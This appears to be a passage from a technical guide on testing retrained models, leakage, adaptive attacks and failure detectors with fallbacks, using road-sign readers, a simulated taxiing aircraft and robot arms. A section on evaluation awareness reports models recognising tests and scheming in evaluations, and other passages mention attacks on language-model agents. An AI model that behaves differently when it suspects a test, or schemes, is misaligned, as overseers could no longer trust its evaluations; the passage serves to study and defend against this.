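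- on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones Claude had worked with

For all ten failures, Claude found methods that improved the target benchmark without lowering capability. The best methods also held up on the withheld benchmarks, in Petri and on the larger models. The withheld benchmarks are the most persuasive evidence because they come closest to testing whether the training fixed the failure in general or only on familiar examples.

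Anthropic measures success as the share of "safety headroom" closed, where headroom is the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. On deception, Claude's method closed 85% and the human researchers' closed 20%. If the untreated model had behaved honestly in 60% of tests, those methods would have raised the rate to 94% and 68%. The human entries were ideas from experienced researchers, while Claude's came from a long loop of testing, so some of the difference may reflect the number of attempts.

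The finding on general ability is encouraging but narrow. Capability benchmarks mostly test problem solving, for example in mathematics or coding, so a model could score as well as before and still refuse more harmless requests.

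## Testing the retrained model before release

Retraining can change a model's answers on inputs it wasn't meant to affect, so a team has to test the whole model again before releasing it. Suppose a team has retrained a road-sign reader on signs in fog, signs in low sun and signs half covered by branches, but has kept two other types of failure out of the training data, signs behind lorry spray and signs with stickers on them. The team writes down the pass conditions for four tests, then runs the old and new models through them.

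| Test | Inputs | Example of a pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal inputs | Ordinary sign images that neither model has trained on, overall and by subgroup (night, country, camera) | The data rule out a loss of 1 point overall and of 3 points in any subgroup |
| Failures trained on | New photographs of signs in fog, in low sun and behind branches | Errors fall by at least half in each family |
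| Reserved families | Spray and stickers | Errors fall overall, and neither family gets clearly worse |
| Attacks on the new model | Attacks from a new search against the retrained weights | Robust accuracy stays above the target when the search gets more compute |

These numbers are only examples, and a team should base its own on the harm each error causes. Subgroups need their own condition because a large drop in one can barely change the overall score. If night images make up 5% of the test set, a 10-point drop in accuracy on them lowers overall accuracy by only half a point.

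The test on trained failures uses new photographs because a network can memorise the old ones. Passing it shows the training worked on those families, but only the test on reserved families shows whether the gain extends to other causes. The attack test comes last because it takes the most compute and its result holds only for the exact weights the team attacked. If the team retrains the model again, it has to repeat all four tests.

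Stored failures can also make retraining look more effective than it was. Suppose an attack on a language-model agent works in 20% of runs, and the team stored it after it succeeded once. The unchanged agent will resist that attack in 80% of new runs, and a team that tests only the new agent will credit the retraining. The remedy is a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one, adapting a method by Kaplan that also includes positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. If a test misses those changes, its failure to find a difference elsewhere is weak evidence that there is none.

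### How many inputs the comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A model that gets a share p of n questions right then has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When two models answer separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The 95% interval for the true difference extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

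To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

inputs. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. For a fall from 95% to 94%, this comes to 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 inputs per model.

Testing both models on the same images usually takes far fewer images than testing each on its own set, because images that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. Suppose the new sign reader fails on 2% of images that the old one read correctly, and correctly reads 1% that the old one got wrong. The difference per image has a variance of 0.03 − 0.01² = 0.0299, so the test needs 7.84 × 0.0299 / 0.0001, or about 2,350 images. With 2,500 images, the paired interval for the change runs from −1.7 to −0.3 points, so the team can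 tell that accuracy fell. If each model had been scored on its own 2,500 images, the interval would run from −2.3 to +0.3, and the team could not tell whether accuracy had fallen.

For results that are simply right or wrong, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the images on which the models disagree. Here the new model got 50 images wrong that the old model got right, and 25 right that the old model got wrong. The statistic is (50 − 25)² / (50 + 25) = 8.3, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Pairing helps less when retraining changes many answers. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 10.4% of images, and the paired test would need 8,150 images, as many as an unpaired test.

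A retrained model can be less accurate than the old one even if a test finds no significant fall. With 200 images, almost any model would pass if the test only required no significant fall. The table's stricter condition requires the whole 95% interval for the change in accuracy to lie above −1 point. If the two models are equally accurate and disagree on 3% of images, the new one has an 80% chance of passing with about 2,350 images. If it is half a point worse, it needs about 9,400 for the same chance.

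With about 260 images from one subgroup, a retrained model as good as the original has the same 80% chance of passing a test that rules out a 3-point loss. But if ten subgroups are tested this way, the model would pass all ten tests only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With about 610 images per subgroup, it would have a 99% chance of passing each test and about a 90% chance of passing all ten.

Testing many subgroups for significant falls in performance can produce false alarms. With 20 subgroups and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 64%. Leaderboards have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

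All these figures assume independent inputs, but variants of one photograph are not independent. If a model gets either all 30 variants of each photograph right or all 30 wrong, 3,000 variants give only as much information as 100 photographs. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he ignored it. The test would need about nine times as many passages to bring the true standard error down to 0.44.

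### Leakage from training into the test

*Leakage* means that the test shares something with the training data, which makes the score too high. Data augmentation can easily cause it by accident. DeepTest, for example, used the same filters to make the fog in its training and test images.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, trained a classifier to find products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They left some test photographs unaltered, darkened others by 20%, 40% or 60%, and shrank the rest by 5%, 10% or 15%, as if the camera had moved back. Their full training recipe included brightness changes and shrinking over the same ranges, so a good score on the altered photographs might have come from training under the test conditions. They therefore trained a second classifier without those augmentations and based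 their conclusions about robustness on that one.

The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective product gets a higher defect score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 50%. CSAD and SALAD are existing detectors that score a product at least partly by how much it differs from images of good ones.

| Detector | Unaltered photographs | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
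| Full recipe | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without the overlapping augmentations | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |

The overlapping augmentations added 1.6 points in mixed conditions and 1.7 on unaltered photographs. Both classifiers lost less than a point when conditions changed, so the overlap doesn't explain why they held up. The researchers had to train the second classifier to learn this. That classifier still trained on blur and noise, which may have helped. The darkening was also done in software and didn't reproduce the sensor noise and uneven light of a real dim factory.

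Removing the exact test corruptions from training may not be enough for a fair test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested networks on motion blur, which was not in any network's training data. Networks trained on overlaid copies of an image, each shifted or turned a little, did much better than an ordinary network, because the overlaid copies look like blur. Training on colour changes gave no gain.

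The researchers measured this resemblance by running images through a network with and without each alteration and recording the average change in the network's features. They then took the distance from each test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, training recipes with a smaller distance tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. When the researchers mixed impulse noise with motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared from the mixture.

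Training with patched noise cut a ResNet-50's error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the C-bar version. Mintun and colleagues conclude that developers should hold out whole types of corruption that look unlike the others. They add that the four extra corruptions Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the 15 in the test for this purpose.

A pretrained model's training data may already include the reserved family. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that pictures like those in ImageNet-C were easy to find in a web-scale training collection. A team that starts from a web-trained model therefore can't make blur new to the model by leaving it out of its own augmentations. It should reserve something specific to its task, such as lorry spray photographed with its own cameras.

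Scores on reserved families also become less reliable when a team reuses those families to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries 20 retrained versions that are all 94% accurate on a reserved family and scores each on 500 images from that family. If their errors are unrelated, the best will appear about 96% accurate by luck. The team should choose between versions on one set of families and keep another set for a single test of the chosen version.

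### Attacks aimed at the new model

Testing the retrained model on old attacks overstates its robustness because the model has often trained on those attacks or similar ones. Those attacks also come from looking for weaknesses in an earlier model, while a real attacker will look for weaknesses in the new one. The old attacks are still useful as a quick check that earlier failures have not come back.

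Researchers once measured robust accuracy with attacks they had tuned themselves, and a badly tuned attack makes a weak defence look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which needs no tuning and is used by RobustBench. The paper identifies two common faults in PGD, one of which is its fixed step size. AutoAttack's version of PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

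The other fault was in the loss. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all its answers the same but pushes the probability of the top class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss then becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein added a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

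loss = −(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct answer is "30" and the model gives scores of 12 to "30", 9 to "80" and 2 to "50", the loss is −3/10. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so the attack can continue.

The researchers ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the reduction was more than 10%. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences. Some defences make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, so Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from RobustBench if they have zero gradients, give random answers or solve an optimisation problem for each input. AutoAttack also warns users when its result may be unreliable.

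A model that passes AutoAttack still needs testing against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority.

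The team should rerun the attack search from scratch on the retrained model and attack the complete system, including any filter in front of the model. It should then double the search effort. If the attack success rate is still rising, the measured robustness is too high. For image classifiers, the team can also test the attack by letting it change pixels without limit. The attack can then replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to almost zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty.

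Even a search that finds no successful attack leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. Even a perfect score on the 40 tasks that He and colleagues used for PIPETTE would be compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

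For an agent, each trial has to use a different scenario, because 200 attempts on one scenario mostly measure the same weakness. The bound on the attack success rate also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a new attack method could succeed far more often.

### When the model can recognise the test

A language model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked them up to five questions about where each came from. The models separated the two kinds with an AUROC between 76% and 89%, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can recognize tests when asked, not whether they suspect tests unprompted or act on the suspicion.

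Some models seem to recognise when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied.

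Retraining on simulated attacks may make the agent better at recognizing tests, because it practices in the same kind of sandbox that the team will use for the release test. The team can check for this by running each test task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as invented names and placeholder web addresses, and once with realistic details from its logs. If the agent resists attacks much better when the signs are present, the team should use the results from the realistic version. A small difference suggests only that those particular signs have little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of evaluation awareness the researchers measured.

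### Reading a mixed result

Most retrained models will pass some tests and fail others. Suppose the sign reader gives these results:

| Test | Old model | New model | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal images, overall | 95.0% | 94.8% | −0.9 to +0.5 points |
| Nominal images at night | 93.0% | 91.0% | −4.1 to +0.1 points |
| Fog, low sun and branches | 60% | 85% | +21 to +29 points |
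| Spray and stickers | 65% | 66% | −3 to +5 points |

Overall accuracy passes, because the interval excludes a 1-point loss. The night result fails the condition, but 260 images are too few to show whether the loss is real. The cheapest next step is to label more night images, since retraining now might be unnecessary. If the loss is real, the team can replay more night images in training or keep the old model for night driving. The team can also use the break-even rule to check whether the gain in fog is worth the loss.

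The new model learned to handle the families in its training data, but little of what it learned carries over to spray and stickers. Whether this should block the release depends on what the new model replaces. If the old model is already on the road, holding back the new one leaves drivers with a weaker model, since the new one is better in fog and probably no worse in spray. If this is a first release, the comparison with the old model doesn't matter, and a model that misreads a third of signs in spray may not be safe to use at all. The team could add spray images to the training data, but it would then need to reserve a new family for testing.

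The trend in attack results over several rounds of retraining matters as much as the latest figure. If each round roughly halves the success rate of a fresh search for attacks, another round is probably worthwhile. If the rate stops falling, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the developer should limit what a successful attack can do. For example, an agent that can read email but not send it will still follow some planted instructions, but it can't email the user's files to a stranger.

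A fragile model can also be the right choice if its conditions of use are restricted. CSAD was the most accurate detector on unaltered photographs in Efe and Temizel's table, so a factory that keeps its lights and cameras fixed might reasonably prefer it. Where conditions vary, the remedy depends on how the detector fails. SALAD's AUROC averaged 85.6% when the researchers tested each altered condition separately but fell to 62.3% when they mixed the conditions, because darkening or shrinking a photograph raised its defect scores. A separate threshold for each condition would recover much of that loss. CSAD reached only 75.0% even when tested one condition at a time, so new thresholds could not restore its accuracy. The factory would have to control the lighting and camera position.

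A restriction protects people only if something enforces it. A clock or a light sensor can limit the sign reader to daylight use, but neither can detect a sticker on a sign.

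## Adding a failure detector with a fallback

A failure detector examines each input as it arrives, so it can respond to a sticker or a muddy lens that a clock or light sensor would miss. With their simulated Cessna, Chakraborty and colleagues retrained one copy of the controller on its failures and gave the original a detector and a fallback.

### Finding the states that lead off the runway

The aircraft taxis at a constant 5 metres per second. A neural network uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a formula converts the two estimates into a turning rate. On the main test runway, the aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline.

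To find the dangerous starting states, the researchers gave every state a value V, the aircraft's smallest distance from the runway edge over the next 10 seconds. If the aircraft starts 6 metres from the edge, drifts to within 2 metres and recovers, V is 2. If it crosses the edge by a metre, V is −1. The states where V is zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*, from which this controller will take the aircraft off the runway.

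Simulating every run is slow because the simulator has to draw a new camera image at every step. But the V of a state is the smaller of its present distance to the edge and the V of the next state. If the aircraft is 3 metres from the edge and the controller's next command leads to a state with a V of −1, the present state's V is also −1. The calculation can therefore work backwards from the edge, and it needs only one image and one command per state.

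The researchers collected these for about a million states and trained a small network to satisfy the rule at all of them, which gives an approximate tube. The network takes position, heading, time of day and cloud cover as inputs, so one calculation covers morning, evening and night under clear or overcast skies. Training a single network for all five runways was unstable, so the researchers trained one for each.

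The tube also supplies the labels for a detector. An image is labeled a failure if the aircraft's state lies inside the tube, regardless of the error in the camera network's estimate. Some images with large estimation errors were harmless because the aircraft corrected itself afterwards, while others with small errors started a drift that ended off the runway. A detector trained on estimation errors would stop the aircraft needlessly in the first case and miss the danger in the second.

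### Retraining compared with slowing down

Retraining on images from inside the tube shrank the unsafe set by 20%, but the controller did worse from some starting positions. Adding the detector and fallback leaves the controller unchanged and lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. Slowing down helps because the controller sets how fast the heading changes, so a slower aircraft covers less ground while it turns back towards the centreline. The detector and fallback shrank the unsafe set from 25.75% to 14.83% of states, a 42% reduction.

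The detector lengthens each control cycle from about 30 milliseconds to 40, which slowed the system from 33 cycles per second to 25. At 5 metres per second, the aircraft moves 20 centimetres between commands instead of 15. That is tolerable for taxiing but might not be for a fast drone.

Chakraborty and colleagues did not test retraining and the fallback together, and their figures for the two are only roughly comparable. Both figures measure how much the same original controller's unsafe set shrank, but the researchers don't give the set's starting and final sizes for retraining, so the two percentages may cover different runways or conditions. The fallback can also succeed more easily, because an aircraft that stops on the runway counts as safe even though it hasn't finished taxiing.

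The time window may also make the fallback look better than it is. Stopping from full speed takes 500 flagged images, or 20 seconds at 25 images per second, and the aircraft rolls 50 metres in that time. If the researchers used the same 10-second window as before, an aircraft whose images were all flagged would still be moving at 2.5 metres per second when the window closed. From some of the starting states that the fallback made "safe", the aircraft might just not have reached the edge yet.

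If the two reductions were independent, using both would remove about 54% of the unsafe set. They probably overlap, since the detector and the retrained controller were trained on failures found in the same way. Each also did badly on features absent from its training images, yellow runway lines for the detector and a merging runway for the retrained controller.

The researchers also tried a fallback that switches to noisy position readings, such as those from GPS, whenever the detector flags a failure. This significantly reduced the unsafe set too. If a second sensor is available, this is better than slowing down because it replaces the faulty estimate and lets the aircraft keep going.

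### Setting the threshold

The researchers fine-tuned the detector on 240,000 runway images with labels from the tube. For each new image, it outputs a probability that the aircraft will leave the runway. The usual threshold for a flag is 50%, but missing a failure here is worse than slowing down for nothing, so the threshold should be lower. *Conformal calibration* uses data to decide how much lower:

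1. Set aside failure images that the detector has not trained on.
2. Record the failure probability that the detector gives each one.
3. Choose the largest share of failures that the detector may miss.
4. Set the threshold so that only about that share of the recorded probabilities lies below it.

Suppose there are 999 such images and the detector is allowed to miss 0.5% of failures. The threshold is then the fifth-lowest recorded probability. The detector's probability for a new failure image from the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 gaps below, between and above the recorded ones. The detector misses the failure only if that probability falls in one of the five lowest gaps, a 0.5% chance, so the expected recall is 99.5%.

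This holds however good the detector is. A poor one gets a very low threshold and flags almost everything. The guarantee requires that the new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images.

For the aircraft, a target of 99.5% put the threshold at 1.9%. The researchers tested it on evening images, and the training images came only from mornings and nights. Three of the test runways also appeared in training, but the two at Newark and San Francisco did not.

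| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.0% | 94.3% | 83.5% |
| Calibrated on training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 71.2% |
| Recalibrated with some test images | 99.5% | 87.3% | 65.9% |

Calibration raised mean recall from 98.0% to 99.2%. This was still below the target because calibration assumes that test conditions match those in the calibration set, and the evening light and new runways did not. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set brought recall to the target but lowered accuracy again. A team can do this only if it already has labelled failures from the new place.

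Calibration increases recall only slightly, but this reduces the share of failures the detector misses from 2.0% to 0.8%. If a quarter of 10,000 images are failures, calibration reduces missed failures from 50 to 20 and raises false alarms from about 520 to 1,000, or 16 more false alarms for each additional failure caught. This trade-off is worthwhile for the aircraft because the response to a false alarm is only a 0.01 metre-per-second slowdown, but it would not be if each flag triggered an emergency stop.

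At San Francisco, recall was 99.9%, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. If a quarter of the images there were failures, the calibrated detector flagged about 38% of the harmless images. An aircraft with this fallback would spend much of its time slowing down, a problem that recall does not measure.

Most of the remaining errors came from states near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can lead to different outcomes. Better labels won't fix these errors, but the team can move the threshold or give the detector more information, such as the aircraft's recent path.

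### Detectors that train only on successes

Few systems have a simulator that can label 240,000 images. Robot arms that learn by imitating people have especially little failure data, because nearly all their data shows tasks going well. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen et al., 2025) shows one arm failing to place a square on a peg in six ways, including dropping it early, dropping it late and leaving it tilted. Collecting examples of every such failure is slow, and a detector trained on the collected examples may miss other kinds of failure.

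FAIL-Detect learns from successful runs and flags departures from them. In its best version, a network learns to convert observations from those runs into random noise of a standard size. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce noise that is too large, so the size of the noise serves as the warning score. The threshold changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the robot arm is closing its gripper may be a sign of trouble while it is reaching across an empty table.

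FAIL-Detect also uses conformal calibration, but on successful runs. If conditions match those in calibration, a successful run has at most a chosen probability α of ever crossing the threshold. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee any level of recall. The aircraft's detector was calibrated on failures, so its guarantee covered only missed failures. The guarantee a team can get therefore depends on whether it has data from successful runs or from failures.

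Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs that the detector does not flag. Random guessing would score 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms, but these averages use whichever warning score worked best in each setting, which inflates them. The tests on real arms had only 50 runs per task.

Detectors of this kind can raise false alarms when conditions are unfamiliar. In tests where a robot arm had to fold a crumpled towel, or a green one instead of the white and grey ones in its training data, thresholds calibrated under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Some of those successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms weren't entirely unreasonable. Calibrating on successful runs in the new conditions remedies this, but requires knowing those conditions in advance.

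*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a failure detector that needs only successful runs and a written description of the task. The arm plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Each time the arm plans, the first of Sentinel's two monitors samples many plans, measures how much the overlapping parts disagree and adds this to a running total. The total grows large if, for example, the arm keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds that of nearly all successful runs.

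An arm can plan consistently and still put a cup in the wrong place, and this monitor would miss that failure. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run, the task description and the time limit to a vision-language model and asks whether the arm is making progress. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to catch a stalled arm.

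Together the two monitors detected more than 97% of failures, in simulation and on real robots. This is recall, so it can't be compared with FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy. When Xu and colleagues tested the plan-consistency monitor without the vision-language model, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds for their own best score. In nearly all their simulated settings, the monitor raised its alarms after a successful run would already have ended, which is too late to save the current attempt, though an alarm could still trigger a new one.

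Failure labels seem worth using where they exist. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried two methods that need no failure labels. One flagged images on which five copies of the camera network disagreed, and the other flagged images that looked unusual to the original network. Both marked the wrong parts of the runway. The five copies sometimes all agreed on a wrong answer, and they disagreed about some harmless images.

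### Retrying as a fallback

A robot arm that fails at a task can often try again. Two studies from October 2026 tested retrying on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) added a small detector that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether the current attempt will fail. They trained it on thousands of the model's own attempts, labeled only as successes or failures. When the estimate crosses a threshold, a controller moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the unchanged model continue from there.

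On LIBERO-Long, a simulated set of long tasks, this reduced failures by 19% to 48%:

| Model | Success without retreat | Success with retreat | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The researchers doubled the usual time limit for every attempt, with or without the detector, to allow time for a retreat. The extra time alone raised success by 2.3 to 3.7 points, and the gains in the table are in addition to that. They chose the settings on LIBERO-Long itself, using three of the five sets of random starting conditions. On the other two sets, the gain for π0.5 was 0.7 points instead of 1.6, while the other two models kept their gains. None of the tests used a physical robot, which can knock things over when it moves back along a path.

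On three sets of shorter tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1. The reason is that a retreat can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. If r is the share of failures that the fallback rescues and b the share of successes that it breaks, then

change in success rate = r × (failure rate) − b × (success rate)

On the set where π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time, breaking 1% of its successes would cancel out the rescue of every failure, so the detector's threshold matters. In a separate test on recorded π0.5 attempts, the detector caught 80% of failures with a 2.0% false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.99, and 96% with a 6.1% false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.9. At the lower threshold, one version of the retreat left π0.5 with fewer successes than it had without a detector.

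Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, asked how many rescues would have happened anyway. These models choose their movements partly at random, so an attempt that fails once can succeed when repeated. The researchers ran π0.5 on four simulated tasks, both alone and with a stall detector plus a small network trained to correct the arm. They then reran the model alone as a placebo.

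On a task of hitting a block with a hammer, 63.5% of failed attempts succeeded when rerun with the correction, compared with 43.2% on a plain rerun. Of the attempts that had succeeded, 29.1% failed with the correction, compared with 36.8% on a plain rerun. With a starting success rate of 54.0%, the formula gives a net gain of 0.635 × 46.0 − 0.291 × 54.0 = 13.5 points. The researchers detected no gain on the other three tasks.

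The simplest alternative, a timer that moved the arm back to an earlier position whenever an attempt ran unusually long, gained 15.3 points on the hammer task, with no detectable difference from the trained system. Pausing the arm gained less than two points, so the fallback had to move the arm to be useful. On another task, the scripted retreat turned more successes into failures than a plain rerun did, by about 13 points, although the uncertainty was wide.

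Landeg and Tambe report net changes in success, which lucky reruns don't inflate the way they inflate a count of rescued failures. But they didn't compare their detector with a timer, and some of the gain may not need a trained detector. A team should include a timer and a plain second attempt in its tests. Sheng and colleagues calculate that resetting the scene after each failed hammer attempt and starting again would have gained about 20 points, more than either correction. That requires a way to recognise when an attempt has ended in failure and put the objects back.

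### Classifiers that may abstain

An image classifier can serve as its own failure detector if it is allowed to reject inputs. The simplest version rejects any image on which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Attacks easily defeat this when the classifier is an ordinary network, because such a network can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) changes the training to make rejection work. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give the right answer confidently on every attacked image within the perturbation budget, which leaves its behaviour just outside the budget undefined. The paper's method trains the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. In the paper's illustrated setting, with ten classes, the target probability for the right class is 100% on the ordinary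 image, 41% at a tenth of the budget, and about 10%, the same as guessing, by half the budget. Half of each training batch is ordinary images, so the network still learns to be confident on those.

The classifier rejects images below a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly. As in FAIL-Detect, this threshold limits false alarms, but recall still has to be measured. Stutz and colleagues report that networks trained this way on one kind of attack also resisted larger attacks and attacks of other kinds, and kept more of their nominal accuracy than networks with ordinary adversarial training. They tested the networks with attacks designed to make them confidently wrong, since the threshold rejects low-confidence answers.

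They also explain the better nominal accuracy. If images of two classes are closer together than the distance an attack is allowed to move them, ordinary adversarial training requires the network to give confident, contradictory answers for the same image. Training for low confidence lets the network be confident at each real image and less confident in between.

Rejecting an attack seems easier than classifying it correctly, because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a detector gives the right label for an ordinary image x, and for every image within a distance ε of x it either gives that label or rejects. Anyone who has this detector can build a classifier that never rejects and withstands attacks of size ε/2:

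1. Run the detector on the incoming image, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search the images within ε/2 of the incoming one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search can always find an accepted image, because the detector accepts x itself, which lies within ε/2 of the attacked image. Any other image that the search finds lies at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label must also be right. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector that works up to ε. With unlimited computation, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the size of the perturbations that a model can withstand.

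The search is far too slow to run with a deep network, so nobody would build the classifier, but the construction is useful for checking published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists and needs no more training data. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier without extra data reached about 79%. He checked 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later tests had completely broken many of them.

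The proof doesn't rule out that detection is easier when computing time is limited. Tramèr replies that robust classifiers seemed to be held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power, and that nobody knew how to use extra computation to make them more robust. Results for detectors with mathematical guarantees support his view. The best one he cites for CIFAR-10 came within 3 percentage points of the error rate that his construction predicts from the best guaranteed classifier.

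The proof covers attackers who search for the detector's weak spots within a fixed budget. Evening light on a runway isn't chosen to evade detection, so the aircraft detector's 99% recall is more plausible than the same figure would be against attackers. Rejection also lets attackers stop the system by making it reject every input, as with the PromptGuard filter.

### When to train, when to detect, and when to do both

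Unlike retraining, a detector leaves the model's answers alone, but it interrupts some of them. The table applies this difference to the road-sign reader.

| Failure | Known in advance? | Right answer available? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in moderate fog, common | Yes | Yes | Train on it |
| Sign half covered by branches, rare | Yes | Yes | Train, and detect what remains |
| Sign too blurred for anyone to read | Yes | No | Detect, slow down and wait for a clearer image |
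| Sticker of a kind nobody has seen | No | Not yet | Detect with a threshold set on ordinary images, then collect examples |

The rarer the failure, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. Suppose a detector has 99% recall and a 2% false alarm rate. If one image in 1,000 is a failure, then out of 100,000 images it flags 99 failures and about 2,000 harmless images, so about 95% of its flags are false. That is acceptable if the car only slows slightly, but much less so if each flag calls a person. If one image in ten is a failure, most flags are correct, but the car spends about 12% of its time in the fallback, so training on a failure that common should come first.

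Training on a failure requires the right answer for it, whereas a detector can learn from labels that only record that the attempt failed, as with Landeg and Tambe's robot arms. If nobody has seen the failure yet, the team has only successful runs to calibrate a detector on. That detector will flag some unusual but harmless cases, but its flags also show the team where to look for new failures to label and train on.

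Detecting a failure helps little if the system can't recover from it. Once the aircraft is too close to the edge to turn back, neither a flag nor training on the image helps. The detector has to flag the states that lead to that point early enough for the fallback to work, or the system has to avoid those states, for example by taxiing more slowly near the edge. Similarly, retracing a robot arm's path doesn't pick up a glass the arm has knocked over.

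Using both retraining and a detector makes sense when retraining reduces a failure but doesn't remove it, and a missed case could cause serious harm. A detector learns the failures of one model, so if a team trains it before retraining the sign reader on fog, it will keep flagging fog that the new reader handles well. The team should retrain the reader first, look for its remaining failures, train the detector on those and recalibrate the threshold. It should then test the reader, detector and fallback together, counting both the failures they prevent and the ordinary journeys they interrupt.

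## Alerting a human operator

A car that can't read a speed-limit sign can slow down by itself, but it still won't know the limit, which the driver might. Alerting a person helps when they have time to act, enough information to judge the situation, and the authority to change what the system does, and when they would do better than the automatic fallback.

A short formula covers that last condition. Suppose the fallback alone deals well with a share f of flagged failures. A person responds in time to a share r of them and, when responding, deals well with a share q. If the fallback handles the rest, the alert changes the share of failures handled well by

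r × (q − f)

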